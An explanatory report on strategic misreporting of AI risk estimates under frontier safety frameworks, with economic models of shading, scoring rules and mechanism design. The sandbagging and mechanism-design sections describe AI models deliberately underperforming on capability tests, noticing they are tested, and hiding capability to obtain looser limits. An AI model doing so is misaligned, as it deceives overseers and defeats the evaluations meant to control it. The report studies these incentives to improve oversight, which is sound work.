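# Strategic misreporting of AI risk when an estimate triggers a safety commitment

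## How a risk estimate becomes a safety obligation

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company publishes what it will do if one of its models proves dangerous enough. The company describes a level of capability or risk (the threshold) and attaches a consequence to it (the trigger), such as tighter security, limits on who may use the model, a delayed release, or a halt to development. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with one. The policies began as voluntary promises, but rules in California and the European Union now overlap with them. OpenAI (2026) keeps a separate document for those legal duties and calls its older framework the foundation.

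Under such a policy, a company's spending and schedule depend on a technical estimate. Somebody has to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. This formal judgement is called the determination, and it is separate from the test scores behind it. An evaluator is anyone who produces or signs off the estimate, and an outside assessor is an evaluator whom the company does not employ. In the three frameworks described below, the people with the final say all work for the company whose money and time are at stake.

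### Thresholds and triggers at three companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. (A zero-day is a flaw still unknown to the software's maker.) It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a stated goal. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise this version of the framework, which dates from April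 2025.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the cyber level when it gives attackers "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google then recommends a level of protection against theft of the model, writes a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and withholds external release until an internal body accepts it. The framework lets Google keep its existing protection against theft if the company judges it adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models.

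Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic counts the policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company comes to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of AI progress that automation plausibly explains. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, a nine-fold gain, then a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

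Crossing that line commits Anthropic to plans that include ambitious security research, logging of all critical development work, and outside review of its Risk Reports, the periodic published assessments of catastrophic risk from its models. The stronger measures in the same table are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. A February 2026 rewrite removed its earlier promise to pause. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had nevertheless stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

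Triggering a safety commitment can delay training and require additional computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, after agents in an OpenAI test had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and a new model called Astra had shown signs of Critical cyber ability. OpenAI also estimated that the new monitoring would take roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. These measures were partly a response to the break-in, so they can't be attributed entirely to crossing a threshold.

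### From threat model to published report

Astra also makes a convenient example of the chain from test to determination, because OpenAI published its reasoning at two points along the way.

An estimate starts from a threat model, a written account of who might do what harm with the AI model and what stops them today. OpenAI's staff draft these accounts, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, approves them. This gives the company very wide discretion, because a harm that nobody has modelled is never tested. In 2025, for example, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, saying it did not fit the criteria, which define "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

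Staff then choose the tests. OpenAI runs automated ones with "indicative thresholds", scores fixed beforehand as a sign that a model may have crossed the line, and adds slower "deep dives" such as expert attacks or laboratory studies. Anthropic does not fix its tests in advance. The change log of version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that predefined tests may miss new risks or signal danger too early, and that the best tests change too often for a board to approve each one. This is a fair point, and OpenAI's experience with Astra supports it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on a public benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so they built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra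 again did far better than its predecessor, and also found two previously unknown flaws. But a company that wanted a lower estimate could have cited possible contamination to discard the perfect score, without building a new test.

The next step is elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. The people running the tests decide how many attempts the model gets, which tools and how much computing time it can use, and whether to turn off its refusals of dangerous requests. Too little effort can only lower the score, so OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Elicitation can easily fall short. In an update log reviewing its first year under its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company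 thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

The score is the hardest part of the chain to distort, though someone still chooses which configuration to report. OpenAI's published Astra results, for instance, come from the version for approved security professionals, not the default product. Interpreting the score leaves much more room for judgment, because no formula converts a benchmark percentage into a claim about what attackers could do in the world. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". When Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, it wrote that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

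OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs all this using what the company calls holistic judgement. It can find the threshold crossed, find it not crossed, or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. On 1 September, after experts had watched the model break out of a hardened browser and take over an operating system, the company announced that Astra met the threshold. The framework had not defined the Critical standard for safeguards, so OpenAI was working out what safeguards were required in the same weeks in which it was judging whether Astra had reached the threshold. Google DeepMind has a different kind of discretion. It sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels as an early warning, and when a model reaches one, staff may update the alert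 threshold if they judge the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant.

Even the models being assessed can differ from one determination to the next. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared two Anthropic documents from November 2026. In an amended share prospectus, the company declared that its AI research threshold had been met, "based on what we expect from future models". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety document accompanying its release), dated one day earlier, the company judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true because the threshold covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes.

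At Anthropic and OpenAI, executives make the final decision. Anthropic's internal experts draft the Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, decide. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust are told afterwards, and their approval is needed only if the case relies heavily on the risk that rivals already pose. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a reviewer at GovAI, a research organisation, complains that outsiders cannot tell who may block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

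The last choice is what to publish, and when. OpenAI may redact or summarise its results. Anthropic may also redact its Risk Reports, but it commits to disclosing that each redaction exists. Anthropic's firmest duty to bring in an outside reviewer applies when a report omits important information and covers a model that Anthropic itself judges to have crossed the AI research threshold. That judgement therefore helps determine whether an outsider must check it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review.

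### Forms of misreporting

Each of these choices gives an evaluator a way to move the outcome, and nearly all of the ways have a respectable twin.

| Form | How it moves the determination | Honest reason for the same act |
|---|---|---|
| False number | Staff report a score that the model did not get | None, beyond a clerical slip |
| Weak elicitation | Staff stop before the model has done its best | Time ran out, or nobody knew the better technique |
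| Convenient choice of tests | Staff pick tests likely to land on the wanted side | Old tests wear out or leak into training data |
| Redefined threshold | The company moves the line as a model nears it | Experts understand the danger better than before |
| Selective follow-up | Staff re-examine unwelcome results and accept welcome ones | Surprising results deserve a second look |
| Delay | The estimate arrives after the decision it should have governed | Careful testing takes longer |
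| Wording that hides doubt | Authors write "does not" where they believe "probably does not" | Summaries lose qualifications |

Selective follow-up is the least obvious of these, because every number in the report can be true. Suppose a model is exactly at a threshold, so that a noisy test puts it above the threshold half the time. If staff repeat the test only when the result is above the threshold, and count the model as over only when the second, independent test agrees, the chance of a positive finding drops from one in two to one in four.

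The effect of redefining a threshold is hard to judge even when both texts are available. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The July text covers AI that can substitute for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, with damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic said the change was meant to track the threat more closely. Because the new threshold requires more help from the AI but less harm, it isn't clear from the wording alone whether a given model became more or less likely to cross it.

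Delays in meeting safety commitments vary in seriousness. Anthropic once finished a round of evaluations three days late, gave better elicitation as the reason, and then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes a more serious case, in which Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, apparently breaking promises made to the US government and at international summits.

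Whether a risk estimate triggers a safety obligation can depend heavily on how a company words its conclusion about a rule-out, an argument that a model is safely below a threshold. "We cannot rule it out" and "we do not believe it has crossed" may describe the same evidence and the same level of doubt. OpenAI acted on the first phrase in August, but a company that chooses the second can carry on as before.

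### Intent, direction and sandbagging

Suppose the evidence supports a 40% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, but three evaluators each report 10%. The first believes 40% but reports 10% because the higher estimate would delay a launch. This is shading, which means moving a reported estimate away from the honest one because of what the report will trigger. The second also has the launch in mind, finds plausible-sounding reasons to discount the worst evidence, and sincerely arrives at 10%, which is motivated reasoning. The third arrives at 10% because of a bug in the scoring code, which is honest error. A penalty for lying might deter the first evaluator but would not deter the other two, who do not think they are lying.

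Understating a risk avoids triggering the safety commitment, but some people may have reason to overstate it. An evaluator may want to trigger the commitment because they think the safeguards are overdue, and a company may want its product to look formidable. A company that adds safeguards as a precaution, while openly reporting that it is unsure, has not overstated the risk.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, and any claim of it should say whether the developer or the model is responsible. A developer sandbags when its staff arrange for the model to do badly, for instance by training it to fail at particular tasks. A model can also hold back by itself, in which case the developer may be deceived and publish in good faith a figure that is far too low. OpenAI's remedy for sandbagging by the model is to find an elicitation method that overcomes it or else assume a cautious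 upper bound. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, among the limits of the company's case, that its models may recognise that they are being tested more often than the company believes. The two kinds of sandbagging can reinforce each other, because a developer that is happy with a low score has little reason to ask why it is low.

### Why outsiders can rarely tell

In the example above, all three evaluators publish 10%. To tell them apart, a reader would need each evaluator's private estimate or evidence of it, such as early drafts, forecasts made before the tests, the list of tests that staff ran and left out, the hours spent on elicitation, and the results staff chose to repeat. Published reports rarely include this information, sometimes with good reason, since a full account of how to get weapons advice from a model is itself dangerous. The public learned about Anthropic's missing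 elicitation techniques because Anthropic disclosed the omission.

Anthropic shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and OpenAI's staff may ask for a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed its own procedures. That review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass it by following every step, even if it had distorted its risk estimate.

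## Theory: when shading an estimate pays

An evaluator who would rather stay under a threshold compares what they would lose by crossing it with what they would likely lose by reporting falsely. A small model of these two losses shows which estimates the evaluator will shade and by how much.

### The shading model

Let r be the evaluator's honest risk estimate, m the estimate they report, and T the threshold. If m reaches T, the safety commitment takes effect and the evaluator loses C. Misreporting brings a loss of k(r − m)², where k sets how large the loss is for a given gap between r and m. Because the gap is squared, the loss is very small for slight distortions but grows quickly as they get larger. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) analyses losses of this kind and gives three reasons for them: an audit may lead to punishment for a misreport, falsifying evidence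 takes work, and people tend to dislike lying.

An evaluator whose honest estimate is below T can simply report it. One whose honest estimate is T or higher has only two reports worth considering. The honest report costs C. The cheapest report that avoids the trigger is just under T and costs k(r − T)². Going lower still would cost more and gain nothing. So shading pays when

k(r − T)² < C, which is the same as r < T + √(C/k).

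With a threshold of 10% and k equal to 1 per squared percentage point, a stake of C = 4 makes the square root of C/k 2 percentage points, so every honest estimate from 10% up to 12% is reported as just under 10%. Quadrupling C to 16 doubles the width of this band, which then runs up to 14%.

| Honest estimate | Cost of reporting just under 10% | Report if C = 4 | Report if C = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
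| 9% | No need to | 9% | 9% |
| 11% | 1 | Just under 10% | Just under 10% |
| 13% | 9 | 13% | Just under 10% |
| 15% | 25 | 15% | 15% |

In this model, shading affects estimates close to the trigger. An evaluator would hide an honest estimate of 30% only if C were above 400. That is mildly reassuring, but a company whose AI systems improve step by step will eventually have an estimate close to the trigger. If the honest estimate rises by two points with each new system, a four-point band of shading delays the trigger by two systems.

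The square root comes from the assumption that the cost grows with the square of the gap. A flat dislike of telling any lie, however small, would stop the evaluator from shading if it outweighed C, and would otherwise narrow the band.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) derives the same inequality for an AI agent that must state its confidence before it acts and may act alone only if the stated figure exceeds a threshold. This agent gains by reporting too high rather than too low. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, training or selection pushes the agent's reports away from the truth even if the agent never reasons about deceiving anyone. The proof doesn't cover companies, but a company that kept promoting the people whose estimates caused the least trouble might end up with shaded estimates in much the same way.

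The model also predicts that published reports will cluster just below the threshold and leave a gap above it. Suppose that evaluators produce ten honest estimates in every one-point interval, from well below the threshold to well above it. With C = 4, they report the twenty estimates between 10% and 12% as just under 10%. Readers then see thirty reports between 9% and 10%, including the ten that were already there, and none between 10% and 12%. With C = 16, they see fifty reports just under the threshold and none between 10% and 14%. Economists call this bunching and look for it wherever a payoff jumps at a threshold. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, calls such a jump a notch and reviews methods, first developed for taxes, that use bunching to study how people and firms respond.

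Bunching also hurts honest evaluators. In the example with C = 4, two thirds of the reports between 9% and 10% are false, so a sensible reader would doubt even an honest report of 9.9%.

### Noisy tests and vague thresholds

The value of k depends partly on how easily somebody else could catch the misreport. Lovén and colleagues show that the number of observations needed to detect a gap between a stated and a true probability grows with the inverse square of the gap. Detecting that a claimed 10% is really 12%, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes about 2,600 comparable cases. Detecting that it is really 11% takes about 10,000. A checker won't have thousands of AI catastrophes to count, and so has to examine the tests behind the estimate instead.

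Noise in those tests lowers k. Suppose an auditor repeats them a fixed number of times and sets a penalty proportional to the strength of the contradiction, measured as the squared gap divided by the squared noise. Doubling the noise then cuts k to a quarter. With C = 4, the shaded band widens from two points to four, just as it did when the stake quadrupled. An evaluator who wants to be able to shade an estimate has a reason to leave the tests noisy, such as by running them only a few times.

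Motivated reasoning also lowers k, because the evaluator avoids the discomfort of lying and leaves no written admission for an investigator to find.

A numerical threshold like 10% is a simplification. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frontier safety frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, and no standardised external audits check whether companies comply. This suggests that k is often low. Shading also takes a different form when a committee decides by overall judgement, as at OpenAI, because the chance that it declares a threshold crossed probably rises gradually with the risk that its staff report.

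Suppose the chance of triggering the commitment rises evenly from zero at a reported 5% to certainty at a reported 15%. Lowering the report by one percentage point then lowers that chance by 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.1 × C. The evaluator shades the report until a little more distortion would hurt them as much as it helps. This happens when 2k(r − m) = 0.1 × C, a version of a formula that Lovén and colleagues derive for gradual approval rules. With k = 1, the distortion is 0.2 points if C is 4 and 0.8 points if C is 16. Everyone in this range shades a little, so reports don't bunch at any one value. If a framework works like this, the absence of bunching is no evidence of honesty.

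A gradual rule distorts reports less than a sharp line does, but it also lets through some models that should have triggered safeguards and holds back some that should not have. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study a decision-maker who pays for accurate reports and also uses them to grant or refuse approval. They prove that whenever perfect sorting is possible, the best approval rule is never linear in the report, and that any nonlinear rule makes some reporters worse off if they report truthfully. The decision-maker therefore creates the temptation to misreport by trying to decide well, though Lovén and Tarkoma also show that one who knows the size of the reporter's stake can correct for the distortion by moving the approval threshold.

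### Why paying for accuracy is not enough

Forecasting tournaments have a standard remedy for careless or dishonest estimates, the proper scoring rule. This is a payment formula under which a forecaster with no other stake does best by reporting an honest probability. The quadratic version, also called the Brier score, charges the forecaster the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes r and reports m expects to lose

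r(1 − r) + (m − r)².

The forecaster can't avoid the first part. The second part is zero only if the report is honest.

But the second part is tiny for small lies. Someone who believes 12% and reports 9.9% loses an extra 0.021², or about 0.00044, on top of an unavoidable 0.1056. If staying under the threshold is worth $1 million to the forecaster, then to outweigh that gain the contract would have to pay about $2.3 billion more for a perfect forecast than for a completely wrong one. With any ordinary payment, a scoring rule raises k only slightly.

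The shaded forecast will also usually look better afterwards. If the true chance is 12%, the event does not happen 88 times in 100, and each time a forecaster who said 9.9% scores better than one who said 12%.

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, analyses forecasters who care about the decision their forecast leads to. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if the chance of rain is low enough and otherwise rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so she gains by exaggerating the chance of rain. The mayor can restore honesty by compensating the forecaster for what she loses when the ceremony goes to the park, but has to know how much that is. With only a rough idea of the stake, the mayor can limit the misreporting but in general can't eliminate it. An outsider who wanted to do the same with an AI company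 would have to work out how much a month's delay would cost it, and the company would be the main source of the figures.

A safeguard triggered by an AI risk estimate may prevent the event that would have tested the estimate, whereas acting on a rain forecast doesn't change whether it rains. If a company reports a 12% risk, adds safeguards, and nothing bad happens, nobody can tell whether the safeguards worked or the estimate was too high.

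This creates a reason to lie even for experts who don't care what the decision is. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks likelier to be profitable. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays experts for improving the forecast of whichever option it chooses. If the expert is honest, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because they didn't improve the wind forecast. If the expert falsely says that wind has no chance, the company picks solar and never tests the claim about wind, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

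Chen and colleagues prove that strict incentives for honest predictions require the decision-maker to choose every option with some probability. The decision-maker would therefore sometimes have to release a dangerous AI model without the safeguards that the forecast was meant to trigger. This would be very hard to justify, particularly when the forecast is of a catastrophe.

Rewarding accuracy can also push an estimate up. Proper scoring rules give better expected scores when the outcome is closer to certain, so forecasters who can influence the outcome have a reason to make it more predictable, a problem that *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) addresses. Suppose a forecaster with no commercial stake honestly puts the risk at 8%, the threshold is 10%, and the triggered safeguards would cut the risk to 1%. If the forecaster reports 8%, the safeguards stay off and the expected loss is 0.074. Reporting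 10% turns them on and lowers the expected loss to 0.018, even though the forecast is now nine points too high.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out what a client can elicit from an expert whose recommendation the client always follows. Without spoiling the expert's incentive to recommend the best action, the client can strictly reward honesty only about how well off it should expect to be if it takes that action, and not about the probability of a particular outcome, such as a catastrophe. The payment schemes that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's project. Many employees of AI companies own shares in the company, but if much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, those shares don't make an employee's interests match the public's.

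### When a false report costs nothing

If k is zero, a report is what economists call cheap talk. The sender can claim anything without penalty, and the reader knows this. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that such reports can still be informative if the two sides' interests are close enough. The sender can then credibly reveal the rough range in which the truth lies, but not the exact figure. The closer their interests are, the more the reader can learn.

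A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare analyzes a simple case in which an adviser always wants a somewhat higher decision than the decision-maker does. An AI company would more often want a lower one, so the example here reverses the adviser's preference. In this example, the risk can be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants the strictness of the safeguards to match the risk, and the company wants them 0.1 less strict. The company can report either "low" or "high", and the regulator sets the strictness to the average risk implied by that report.

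The company will use the words consistently only if it is indifferent between "low" and "high" at the dividing line, which puts the line at 0.7. "Low" covers risks from 0 to 0.7 and leads to safeguards of 0.35, while "high" covers 0.7 to 1 and leads to safeguards of 0.85. At a risk of 0.7, the company would like safeguards of 0.6, halfway between 0.35 and 0.85. If the company wants safeguards 0.2 below the risk instead of 0.1, the line moves up to 0.9. At a gap of 0.25, the words carry no information and the regulator can ignore them.

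An admission of high risk means the true risk lies in a narrow range, while a reassurance is consistent with most of the scale and becomes vaguer as the conflict of interest grows. An outsider who can't check a company's evidence should therefore learn more from "we have crossed the threshold" than from "we have not", at least when crossing it hurts the company.

AI companies' risk reports fall somewhere between cheap talk and guaranteed honesty, because companies keep records and employ people who might object or leak. In Kartik's model of this middle ground, reports go from extremely distorted to almost truthful as k, the weight on the penalty for lying, rises from near zero towards infinity. In between, readers expect distortion and correct for it, so they would also correct an honest report and end up believing something less favourable to the sender than the truth. Senders distort partly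 to avoid this, even though readers aren't fooled on average. Similarly, a company with a reputation for shading would gain little credit from a single honest estimate.

### What each evaluator stands to gain

So far, C has been a loss to the evaluator. In the same model, an evaluator who benefits from crossing the threshold shades estimates upward. If triggering the commitment is worth 4 to the evaluator and k is 1, honest estimates between 8% and 10% are reported as 10%, and reports cluster just above the threshold. Most evaluators have reasons to shade in both directions, so the direction they choose depends on which reasons are stronger.

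| Evaluator | Gains from a low estimate | Gains from a high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | A release on schedule, with no new safeguards to pay for | Publicity, rules that burden rivals more, less blame after an accident |
| Safety staff | Good relations with colleagues, and a higher value for their shares | A larger budget, safeguards they already wanted, less blame |
| Paid auditors | Repeat business from the company | Follow-up work, a name for rigour, less blame |
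| Unpaid testers | Access to the next model | Attention, and donations from people worried about AI |
| Government institutes | Companies' cooperation, and approval from ministers who want growth | A larger budget and more powers, less blame |

These reasons follow from each evaluator's position. They don't show that any particular person has acted on them.

Executives usually have the largest stake in the estimate. Their stake is high when a rival is about to release a competing model, and low when the company has already built the required safeguards for some other reason. A company that announces it has crossed the threshold when those safeguards are already in place gives up very little, so the announcement is weak evidence of how it would behave under pressure.

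Executives have reasons to overstate risk, but these may not affect the formal determination much. Describing a model as dangerously capable can impress customers and investors. If lawmakers then turn voluntary thresholds into legal duties, a large company can spread the cost of compliance over far more revenue than a start-up can. But an executive can get most of these benefits by sounding alarmed in interviews and speeches, while still giving a low estimate in the determination and not triggering the commitment. Executives who want to avoid blame have more reason to overstate risk in the determination itself, because a formal warning on file protects them more after an accident than a remark in an interview.

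Safety staff have less at stake, and their incentives are more mixed. A high estimate may delay colleagues' work and lower the value of their own shares, but it may also bring their team more people and computing power, or force the company to adopt protections they have long argued for. Because they know the evidence best, a deliberate lie probably causes them more discomfort than it would cause an executive who has read only a summary, but the same knowledge helps them find respectable reasons for the answer they prefer.

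Test results are easier to shade downwards than upwards, because weak elicitation can only lower a score. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) models the same asymmetry by letting an AI system certify any capability below its own but none above it. Someone who wants a higher estimate has to rely mostly on how the results are interpreted, for instance by arguing that a modest score would translate into serious harm.

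Paid auditors may be tempted to report low estimates because the company whose model they judge also decides whether to hire them again. Kartik cites a similar case in finance, where analysts tend to inflate their recommendations for a stock if their brokerage firm has an underwriting relationship with the company. Accuracy also improves the analysts' pay and later reputation, which raises k. An auditor with many clients can risk losing one to protect its reputation, but there are only a few leading AI companies, so an auditor that specialises in them can't easily replace a client. A high estimate can also bring the auditor more work if the company then orders further tests, and it protects the auditor if the model later causes harm.

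An auditor's stake may be easier to counter than an executive's. Wüthrich, York and Parkes study a decision-maker who consults several advisers with competing interests. If those interests come from bribes by a rational third party, a decision-maker with a large enough budget can prevent manipulation entirely by making bribery too expensive. The result doesn't extend to advisers who care about the decision for their own reasons. An audit fee isn't a bribe, but it also comes from outside and somebody else could outbid or replace it, whereas an executive's interest in the launch is part of the job.

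An outside tester who refuses payment still has a stake in the result. Academic and non-profit testers often need early access to a model, and the company that grants it can refuse next time. The value of future access then works like C, and may be large for a small group whose research depends on it. The company doesn't need to threaten to withhold access, because the tester can foresee that it might. Such a tester might leave the numbers unchanged but soften the conclusion. Other incentives favor alarming findings, which attract press coverage and can help with fundraising, especially from donors who support the group because they are already worried. Some testers also chose this work because they think the dangers are large, and may sincerely interpret an ambiguous result as a sign of danger.

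Government institutes don't sell anything to AI companies, but an institute without legal powers to demand access depends on their goodwill, as an unpaid tester does. It also answers to ministers, who may want investment and fear driving companies abroad. But a high estimate supports the case for a bigger institute with stronger powers. Blame probably matters more to government institutes than to the other evaluators. If officials clear a model that then helps somebody carry out an attack, they are publicly blamed for the mistake. If they hold back a model that would have been harmless, the losses are spread over many people and nobody can prove that it was a mistake. An institute that can block a release therefore has a reason to overstate the risk. One that can only advise carries less of the blame and has more reason to keep the companies cooperative.

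## Theory: which reporting rules resist manipulation

How much an evaluator gains by shading a risk estimate depends partly on the rules for what a report triggers, who checks it, and what happens to someone who misreports. Economists call the choice of such rules mechanism design. The designer sets the rules in advance, knowing that people will use their private information in their own interest, and tries to make honest reporting their best option.

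In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (September 2026), the economists Dirk Bergemann, Andrew Koh and Stephen Morris apply this approach to frontier safety frameworks. They treat a framework as a public commitment that sets an AI system's permissions based on a report of capability, such as a set of test scores.

### Why tighter limits invite concealment

They start from the premise that an AI can hide a capability but can't fake one. For example, an AI that can break into a hardened server can pretend that it can't, but an AI without the skill can't fake a successful break-in. A high score therefore proves that the AI has at least that much capability, while a low score is only weak evidence that it can't do better.

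Suppose the designer can only cap what the AI may do, such as by limiting its spending or the software it can use. Bergemann, Koh and Morris show that a schedule of caps produces truthful reports if and only if permissions never fall as reported capability rises. An AI can always get the permissions of a less capable one by doing badly on the test, so if permissions fall at any point, an AI just above the drop gains by underperforming.

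Unfortunately, the ideal schedule may fall. In their example, the right action in each situation lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The AI sees the right action but prefers to overshoot it by an amount b, its bias. Its capability c is the highest action it can take. A cap limits the overshooting, but also stops the AI from acting strongly enough when the right action is above the cap. If the human's loss is the square of the error, these two harms balance at a cap of 1 − b. An AI whose capability is below 1 − b needs no cap below that capability.

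The authors then let bias rise with capability, using the formula b = 0.4c − 0.1.

| Capability | Bias | Ideal cap | Best cap that keeps reports honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Under the ideal caps, an AI with capability 1 gets a cap of 0.70 if it does its best on the test and 0.75 if it performs like an AI with capability 0.75. It wants to overshoot, so it deliberately underperforms to get the looser cap.

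The paper's Proposition 3 gives the best schedule that avoids this. When bias rises with capability, the designer should set one ceiling for every AI, based on the average squared bias of those able to reach it. If capabilities are evenly spread up to 1, the ceiling in this example is about 0.75. The designer would then do equally well without the test. The common ceiling adds little error in this example. For the most capable AI, the average squared error is 0.055, compared with 0.054 under its ideal cap and 0.072 with no cap.

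If more capable AIs are less biased, the ideal cap rises with capability, and no AI gains by hiding how capable it is. If bias first rises with capability and then falls, the designer should give AIs of middling capability the same cap and set a looser one for the most capable AIs, which can prove their capability.

These results assume that caps are the designer's only tool. At the other extreme, if the designer can observe exactly what the AI did and what the situation called for, they can attach a reward or penalty to every combination of the two and get the ideal outcome.

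### From an AI to a company

The agent in this theory is an AI, but a developer can also hide what its AI can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that bad actors may train AI models to subvert tests for dangerous capabilities. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats regulation as a mechanism designed by the regulator, with AI companies as the agents. Whether the result about caps applies to a company depends on how closely its position resembles the AI's.

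The company must prefer looser limits, which it usually does. It must also be able to conceal capability at little loss to itself. Weak elicitation and sandbagging by the developer can both conceal capability without making the AI worse at the work customers pay for.

The assumption that nobody can fake capability is less plausible for a company, whose staff could raise a benchmark score by training the AI on leaked answers. *Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024) calls evidence "semi-hard" if it can be falsified, but only at a cost. If evidence of capability is semi-hard, a company still gains by hiding capability wherever higher capability brings fewer permissions. But making permissions rise with capability no longer guarantees honesty, because some companies would inflate their scores to get the extra permissions.

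The theory also assumes that the agent knows its own capability. A company may not know what its AI can do, and can avoid finding out. Rules that make honest reporting the company's best option don't by themselves give it a reason to investigate further. The theory also requires the designer to commit to the rules. A company that writes its own framework is both designer and agent, and can rewrite the rules when they become inconvenient, so the result fits a law or a binding contract better than a voluntary policy.

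With those reservations, frontier safety frameworks give companies an incentive to conceal capability, because the limits tighten as a company reports higher capability. The limits tighten for a good reason, which is that a more capable AI can do more harm. The incentive to conceal is strongest where a report would trigger a halt.

A company's equivalent of a common ceiling would be to apply the same safeguards to every new frontier AI system, whatever its test results. This would remove the reason to hide capability, but it would also waste money on harmless systems and leave the most dangerous one with safeguards meant for the average. That compromise does little harm in the example because the loss is a modest squared error. It could do far more if the most dangerous system might cause a catastrophe.

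### Graded triggers

Splitting the safeguards into steps reduces what an evaluator gains from each lie. In the shading model from the previous section, an evaluator who would lose C = 4 by reaching a 10% threshold shades every honest estimate between 10% and 12%. If a quarter of the safeguards instead starts at each of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, the evaluator loses 1 at each step and shades only the estimates within one point above it.

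The four steps create four one-point bands in place of one two-point band. If honest estimates are evenly spread, the number of shaded reports doubles, but each one avoids a quarter of the safeguards, so the total safeguards avoided fall by half. More generally, splitting a trigger into n equal steps, far enough apart that nobody shades an estimate past two steps at once, multiplies the number of shaded reports by √n and divides the total safeguards avoided by √n.

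Boutilier gives a reason to worry less about small lies near a threshold. A sensible decision-maker is nearly indifferent between two options at the point where they switch from one to the other, so a misreport there does them little harm. This holds only if the threshold is in the right place. Keeping the exact threshold secret or partly randomising the decision means the expert can't be sure a given lie will work. Boutilier finds that both reduce the temptation to lie without removing it. Secrecy doesn't help under a voluntary framework, because the company set the threshold itself.

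Graded triggers need safeguards that can be applied by degrees. A company can tighten security or widen access gradually, but a halt is hard to apply partially. In the example, the steps also burden developers whose systems are at 6%, and leave systems at 12% with only half the safeguards the single trigger would have required.

### Random back-checks and penalties

A back-check is an independent repeat of a measurement, used to catch a false first report. It deters a false report if

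probability of detection × penalty > gain from the false report.

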